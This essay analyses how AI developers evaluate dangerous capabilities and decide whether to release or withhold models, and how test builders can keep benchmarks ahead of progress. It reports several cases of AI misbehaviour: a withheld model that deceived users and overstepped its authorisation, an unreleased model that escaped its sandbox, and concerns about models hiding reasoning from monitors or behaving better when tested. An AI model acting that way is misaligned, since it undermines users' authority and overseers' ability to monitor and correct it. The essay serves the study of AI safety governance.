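This arrangement is especially useful when a developer can't decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In Anthropic's crop-disease exercise with this model, two of the three teams without specialists beat all three teams that had them. Graders estimated that people without AI would have needed an average of 72.5 working days for what the teams did in 16 hours.

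If Anthropic had considered only the threshold, it could have released the model with no extra protection in this area. Instead it blocked Fable's most advanced biology capabilities and began to set up a programme through which vetted researchers could use them. This is sensible whether p is 10 percent or 40 percent, because most users lose very little.

Some users do have harmless requests blocked. Anthropic made the first filters robust and broad so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and left making them more precise for later. By September, it had reduced the false alarms and allowed all users of Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. It still chose a wide safety margin for hacking, and acknowledged that some false alarms would continue.

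The main weakness of releasing a model in two forms is that the dangerous version still exists. Anthropic considers its hacking filters extremely hard to break, but they wouldn't stop someone who stole the weights. It wrote in June that a sophisticated, determined state "could have a significant chance" of getting at the unfiltered biology abilities. The 80 percent in the table therefore varies by attacker, because safeguards might prevent nearly all the harm that amateurs could do but much less of what a state could do.

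Anthropic answered that it saw no sign that such states were making this a priority, and that the risk was no higher than for other models already on the market. The first point is relevant, since L depends on whether anyone tries. The second is only partly convincing. Stealing Anthropic's model adds little harm if the thief could get the same help elsewhere, but if every company reasons this way, they can all become less careful. Stelling and colleagues criticised several frameworks for measuring risk relative to competitors.

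In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the plan was to approve access customer by customer.

### Withholding a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and did more than people had asked without checking with them. It had also done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested how well it stayed within what the user had authorised and how well it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':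 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

OpenAI based this decision on the model's behaviour, which it could measure well enough to compare two models. The case is still relevant to capabilities that nobody can measure, because a developer that cannot argue its model is unable to cause harm has to rely on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra had not behaved well enough to rely on. Filters would not have helped much, because they mostly detect users with bad intentions, and this model could overstep while doing an ordinary task for an honest user.

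The trait that caused the trouble was also one that customers want. Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Withholding the model was probably not very expensive, however, because OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). A company whose only strong model failed the same tests would find the decision much harder.

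Withholding a model does far less to reduce the risks inside the company, where staff use unreleased models to write code and run experiments, often with access to systems that no customer could reach. OpenAI had learned this during the summer, when an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident, along with the early evidence about Astra, as a sign of growing risk. The company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according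 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Because of the risk from internal use, the zero remaining loss in the "withhold" column was too optimistic. To remove that risk as well, a company would have to stop using the model or never train it. The risk is not a reason to release the model, though, because the company's staff would use a released model too.

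*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, including the version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis. Many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely. Some want to keep the strongest ones inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods. Others think the problem can be fixed.

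Two dozen anonymous sources are good evidence that the debate is real, but not of how many employees take each side. Several also said they feared executives would put profit before safety, though executives would presumably describe their motives differently.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training. The company had delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. The spokesperson's point is right, but it is a reason for better protection inside the company and doesn't help anyone decide which models are fit to release. Mills also describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders the benefits through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. That would resemble Fable and Mythos with far fewer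 permitted uses.

OpenAI has begun to write rules for the stages before release. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, it describes different safeguards for three stages. It contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them. If developers follow this approach, they will have to deal with an uninformative capability test months before anyone discusses a launch.

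A withheld model also gets less scrutiny, because companies normally publish a system card only when they release a model. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without offering the model for general sale. If companies increasingly withhold their strongest models, the public will know least about the most important ones unless companies routinely publish system cards for withheld models.

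### Who decides, and who checks

Executives at both companies make the final decision, and outsiders see little of the advice they get. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from an internal report that the hacking safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The public got a summary that omitted details useful to attackers. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the most important judgment, that the safeguards are good enough for a model that might have High capability.

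Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they graded leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Only Anthropic documents a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate. They use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the largest acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. A company that did this would in effect be publishing its C/L, and people would see at once if it later relaxed the standard. Until then, outsiders have to infer each company's tolerance from what it releases.

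Since autumn 2026, some outside evaluators have had closer access to AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

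These terms are clearly better than sending an evaluator a finished model a few weeks before launch, because an assessor inside the company can see how staff use a model before anyone decides to release it. Developers now rely on that evidence most. But the limits could still matter a good deal. Redactions removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, and with a delay of even a month, a report could come out after the release it covers. The comparison with banks also overstates the assessor's power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices.

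The law gives outsiders some further leverage. California requires a framework that covers internal use as well as releases, and the EU's code of practice requires one that meets set criteria for managing risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for these rules. Anthropic's also brings in outside evaluators, whose findings inform its launch decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains that it depends on legal limits for computing power, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore count as a serious risk under one OpenAI document and not the other.

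Both sets of rules work through the developer's own framework, so what a company must do when its tests are uninformative depends largely on what it has written there. If the company has promised to treat a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out, it must add safeguards once a test is saturated, and a regulator could check fairly easily whether it had done so. If it has promised only to make an overall judgment, the regulator would have to argue that the judgment was poor enough to break the promise. A company worried about fines therefore has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording, even if it intends to be just as careful.

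## How test builders can prepare for the next capability level

If a developer has promised to treat a capability threshold as crossed whenever its tests are uninformative, its models will stay restricted until someone supplies a harder test. METR took nine months to replace its task suite, and developers kept releasing stronger models in the meantime. To avoid such a gap, a test builder has to start before the model to be tested exists, which means guessing how capable that model will be.

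### How good the forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. The largest errors came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who assumed that whatever these heads promised within six months would take 6 to 18 months would have predicted progress fairly well.

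Todd's own forecast for the FrontierMath problems shows how badly a test builder could have misjudged their difficulty. Todd predicted a score of 32 percent, but models reached 94 percent, a gap of 3.5 units of ability on an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1. A builder who relied on the forecast would have expected a test with plenty of room for scores to rise and ended up with one that was nearly saturated.

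Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, who predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
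| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but their forecasts for software repairs were too high. They were furthest off on hacking, one of the areas where developers most need to rule out capabilities. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters ignored the existing trend because the puzzles looked hard, and that others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

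They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks from medium to high, which it did. This is weaker evidence that they underestimated the models, because OpenAI raised the rating partly as a precaution.

These forecasters expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A builder who picks cautious experts will probably get lower forecasts. Specialists can also misjudge their own field. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and he had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

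It makes sense for test builders to plan for the fast end of the forecasts, because a test that is too easy is worse than one that is too hard. If models fail a test that is too hard, the developer can still use it to rule out the capability being tested, though not to rank the models. A test that is too easy can't be used for either purpose. The main risk of making a test very hard is that some tasks may be impossible or badly specified, and nobody notices because every model fails them anyway.

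### How much headroom to build

Suppose that time horizons double every four months and a suite takes eight months to build. The best model's horizon doubles twice in that time, so the hardest tasks must be at least four times as long as today's horizon just for the best model to fail half of them on the day the suite is finished. If the suite is to last another year, horizons will double three more times, and the tasks must be 32 times as long. In general, the multiple is

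2^((months to build + months of useful life) / doubling time in months)

The table gives the multiple for a suite that takes eight months to build.

| Time horizons double every | On the day it is finished | After 6 months of use | After 12 months of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 4 months | 4 | 11 | 32 |
| 3 months | 6.3 | 25 | 102 |

The doubling time of horizons matters more than anything else here, and METR first estimated it at seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons doubled about every 3.5 months among more recent models. A builder who relied on the first estimate would have planned for horizons to grow 2.2-fold during an eight-month build, but the later figure implies 4.9-fold growth. If a builder plans for horizons to double every four months and they double every three, a suite meant to last a year after an eight-month build will last seven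 months.

These multiples are also minimums, because they leave the best model passing half of the hardest tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length, it would still pass 12 percent of tasks four times as long as those. A developer that wants the model to fail nearly all of the hardest tasks has to multiply task length by four once more.

Today's horizon is about 40 hours, so a task 32 times as long would take one person 1,280 hours, or 32 weeks of full-time work. A builder could just manage to time someone on such a task during an eight-month build. If horizons keep doubling every four months, then by the end of 2027 an eight-month build will be too short for a person to finish even the tasks needed for the day of release. Builders will then have to estimate the times, as METR already does for most of its long tasks, or stop using human time to measure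 difficulty.

A METR researcher warned in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that models might saturate new tests before they were finished. One partial defence is to check a forecasting method on old data before relying on it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) checked six methods this way. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or computing power, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score.

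But checks on old data can't anticipate a change in the trend itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found such a change around the time reasoning models appeared, but not in every measure. An index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, kept rising at its old pace. Builders of biology tests therefore can't assume that the doubling time for software applies to laboratory work.

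### Early warning from pretraining

Developers train a language model in two main stages, and they can measure something useful after the first. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

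loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity would be 2, meaning that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees tracking progress in prediction as key to understanding the advances in AI. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and an unreleased November model 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*.

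The evaluators Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him admitting that he does not know what these capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Starting from a model with a loss of 0.732 in November, reaching 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the recent pace, and reaching 0.68 would take about four. At the old pace, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68. If the recent pace continues, test builders have less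 time to prepare than METR needed for its last suite.

Loss appeals to test builders because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, it sums up a very broad range of skills, and it hasn't saturated. It can also give advance notice. By August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 on its own test text, practically the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. The computing power used in training would be an even simpler signal, but it has become a poor one. Most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the level that laws in California and New York use to identify frontier models.

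Test builders can't learn from loss which tests to build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. When loss started falling about seven times as fast in 2026, OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not accelerate as much.

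The size of the acceleration is uncertain. 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the bend may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. A sudden drop in loss is still a good reason to start testing earlier and more widely.

### Limits based on loss, and Kaplan's objections

Pachocki also wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. One milestone might be the development of a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. For test builders, a limit would mean that companies didn't train models to the next level of capability until the tests were ready.

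*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in reply on 4 December, gives Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss "an excellent research tool" but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

The most damaging problem with using loss to measure capability is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 even had a lower loss than o3 despite its lower capability score, so a loss limit set between the two would have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through.

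| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These reasoning models came from the same change in training that made the transcript method badly underestimate new models in early 2025. The two signals would have agreed then, and both would have been wrong.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how training winds down, or add a second training objective, without weakening the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a very capable model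 that never used the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text. They think auditors would probably catch anything so crude, but that it might be unclear whether some changes to training count as cheating.

Honest companies would have trouble comparing figures too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 180. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments weren't hard.

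The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A mistake in how one training task rewards a model can teach it to misbehave, and Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks. As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training together. Misbehaviour scores in an automated audit fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that stronger pretraining helps.

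Four models is a small sample, and the largest was the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which hides that reasoning from monitors. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks monitoring models will improve as well. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

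Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit as part of a wider set of rules. But they worry that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken. Tests that reached only slightly beyond the limit would then be overtaken at once.

Kaplan prefers to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is done by AI. Kaplan also supports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's idea that a company should wait a few days after training a new model before using it for capabilities research. A few days is enough time to run an existing test but not to build a new one.

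### Precursor capabilities

A builder can test for a particular skill that a model should acquire before the dangerous one, which safety testers call a precursor capability, instead of relying on a general signal like loss. In a biology test described in Anthropic's September system card, models predict whether altered versions of a virus shell used in medical research will assemble properly. Anthropic calls this a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of an ability to predict the properties of new viral shells. To pass, a model had to do better by reasoning alone than a simple use of a specialised protein model. Mythos 5.1 passed, but Anthropic still judged that it fell below the company's threshold for new kinds of weapon.

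A precursor test is useful only if it gives a developer enough time to act. Suppose that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, safeguards take six months to build, and the developer tests every three months. If a model acquires the precursor capability just after a test, the developer won't detect it for three months and will then need six more to build safeguards. The precursor therefore has to appear at least nine months before the dangerous capability. Task length grows 4.8-fold in nine months, so the precursor task should be at most about a fifth as long as the dangerous one.

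OpenAI's hacking tests gave much less warning than that. The first model to pass all of the canary thresholds came only a month before one that succeeded at some long simulated attacks.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that nobody can justify the assumptions behind this approach, which are that measurable precursors exist and that testers will see them in time. A dangerous capability may follow its precursor before the next test, or one improvement may produce both at once. Their evidence on hacking shows how abruptly this could happen. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. This required no new model, so testing only at each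 new release would have missed the change.

People usually choose precursors based on the order in which humans learn things, but models don't follow that order. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that Anthropic's staff complained that its models didn't check simple facts. If a builder had treated reliable fact-checking as a precursor of original mathematics, the test results would have wrongly suggested that the model wasn't close to doing original mathematics.

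Barnett and Thiergart are right that the absence of a precursor skill can't guarantee that a model is safe, but the evidence for some precursors is much better than for others. For example, an attacker can't take over a network without first breaking into one of its computers, whatever order it learned the skills in. Test builders should prefer steps like this, which the task requires, to skills that people merely tend to learn first. The attacker may still find another way in, so it helps to use several different precursor tests and rerun them whenever the tools around a model improve.

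### Scores without a maximum

With early warning, a builder knows when to start, but the new test must still remain useful for the next few models. In the study of sixty benchmarks, those that experts compiled were less saturated than others of similar age, while keeping a test secret made no visible difference. A more radical approach is to give models an open-ended task, such as making a program run faster, and score how far they get.

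RE-Bench, which METR built, has seven machine-learning problems of this kind. Each comes with working code that the model has to improve. METR scores the starting code as 0 and a result by human experts as 1, then averages the seven scores. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, though the later figure covers only five of the problems.

The scale has no official top, but the estimated best possible results for the seven problems range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. By the end of 2025, models had therefore covered more than half the distance from the starting code to that limit. Some people in the forecasting survey predicted scores above 1.82, apparently without realising that there was a limit. Builders should work out their test's limit before they publish it as open-ended.

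RE-Bench also stopped working as a rule-out test well before models reached its limit. Once models outperformed the experts, higher scores didn't show how close the models were to automating research. Its tasks are tidy and give fast feedback, whereas real AI research involves enormous codebases and many jobs at once. Anthropic's AI research suite had the same problem.

Test builders could add reference scores far above what a single expert can achieve, such as the score a team of ten reaches in three months. Public competitions can provide some of these scores for free. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and the dated records show how human entrants improved over time. A tester can give the AI being tested an old record as a starting point and measure how much of the later progress it reproduces.

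*Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* lists several reasons for caution. The later ideas may be in the model's training data. The public history contains only successes, so nobody can see how many attempts people and AI agents made in between. Methods that work on a model with 124 million parameters may not work on a frontier model.

Restricting tools or attempts, as WeirdML does, also makes a test last longer, but it is usually a mistake in tests used for release decisions. An attacker will use every tool available, and a model that fails only because it was limited to five attempts may still have the ability.

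### Real work with a pass mark fixed in advance

CoBench tests whether a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. This avoids much of the effort of inventing tasks, and new problems will keep appearing as long as the company keeps working. The problems also include messy details that tidier benchmarks leave out.

The test's most valuable feature is its pass mark of 85 percent. Anthropic expects any model that could replace its research staff to score at least that high. This works only if the mark isn't too high. Suppose Anthropic's researchers, given the same material and no memory of the problems, would score 75 percent. A model as good as they are would then fail, and the company would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't replace them. Anthropic could check the pass mark by giving a sample of the problems to engineers who hadn't worked on them.

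Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic's staff found Opus 5 less useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1 ranked lower because its investigations were shorter, though it doesn't think this changed the score much. On an earlier version of the test, Mythos 5 also scored somewhat below the older Mythos Preview.

The virus-shell test had a similarly odd result. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 with some kinds of training data, but Anthropic examined how the two models had approached the task and decided that this wasn't a sign of weaker ability. Each explanation is plausible, but a company that explains away low scores should look just as hard for reasons why a reassuring score might be wrong.

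Misranking models by a few points doesn't matter while they all score far below the 85 percent mark, but it could decide the result once one scores 82. Before then, Anthropic should find out how much scores rise when models have to investigate for longer, and set the mark low enough to allow for that rise. It should also keep the same set of problems, or at least rerun old models whenever it adds problems, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the problems for a change in the models.

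Even a perfect version couldn't show whether a model sees things that people would miss, because Anthropic's engineers had solved every problem in it.

### Comparison with experts on open-ended research

CoBench doesn't cover choosing which experiment to run next, which is a large part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tests this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, but the same coding agent runs the experiments each time, so a model can't do better just by writing better code.

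Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they overtook those attempts around the middle of 2026.

A ratio like this has no maximum, so the test can still rank models. But a developer can no longer use it to argue that its models are worse than experts at choosing experiments. Recruiting better experts would help only briefly. Even if they were twice as efficient as the best of the 24, the margin would disappear within about three months at the current pace, and Opus 5.5 is already ahead of them.

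The result also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is a better researcher than the experts. Eight tasks are a small sample, and company researchers spend months on problems they have to find themselves. The fixed agent is a limitation as well as a strength, since a model might get more done by running its own experiments. A developer worried about acceleration would want to test the whole system, and use the fixed-agent version to find out which part had improved.

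### Problems that nobody has solved

Some test builders now give models problems from current research instead of writing their own questions. FrontierMath has a set of open problems, and the First Proof project gives several AI systems research questions in mathematics. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has published, and there are plenty of hard problems to use.

Each problem can be used only once. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that a published solution may end up in the training data of later models, which would then look more capable than they are. Test builders can release problems in batches and give each batch to several models at the same time. They can then compare those models with each other, though they can't reuse the batch to compare them with next year's models.

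Failures are harder to interpret. A problem that has gone unsolved for decades may need one short trick or a new branch of mathematics, and some conjectures are false. Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August but had a proof by November with an expert's guidance, so it would have been wrong to treat the August failure as an upper limit.

A commenter on the same essay objected that proving theorems, like playing chess or Go, is a guided search in a fairly simple space, so machines might surpass people at it long before they could do most other work. That is a good reason not to infer a model's biology skills from its mathematical skills. The objection applies less to hacking, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt has worked, as it can with a proof.

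Using open problems to test for dangerous capabilities has a further drawback, because solving one can create the danger the developer was testing for. If a model finds a new way into a widely used operating system, that demonstrates its capability, but someone then has to keep the flaw secret until the maintainers fix it. In biology, a developer shouldn't ask a model for a new weapon at all.

A better choice for these fields is a problem with an unpublished solution that the tester knows, such as a software flaw that the maintainers have just repaired in private. The tester can estimate its difficulty from how long people took to find it, and can check the answer immediately. Such problems stop being useful once the repair becomes public, so a builder would need an agreement with software companies for a steady supply before the next model is ready.
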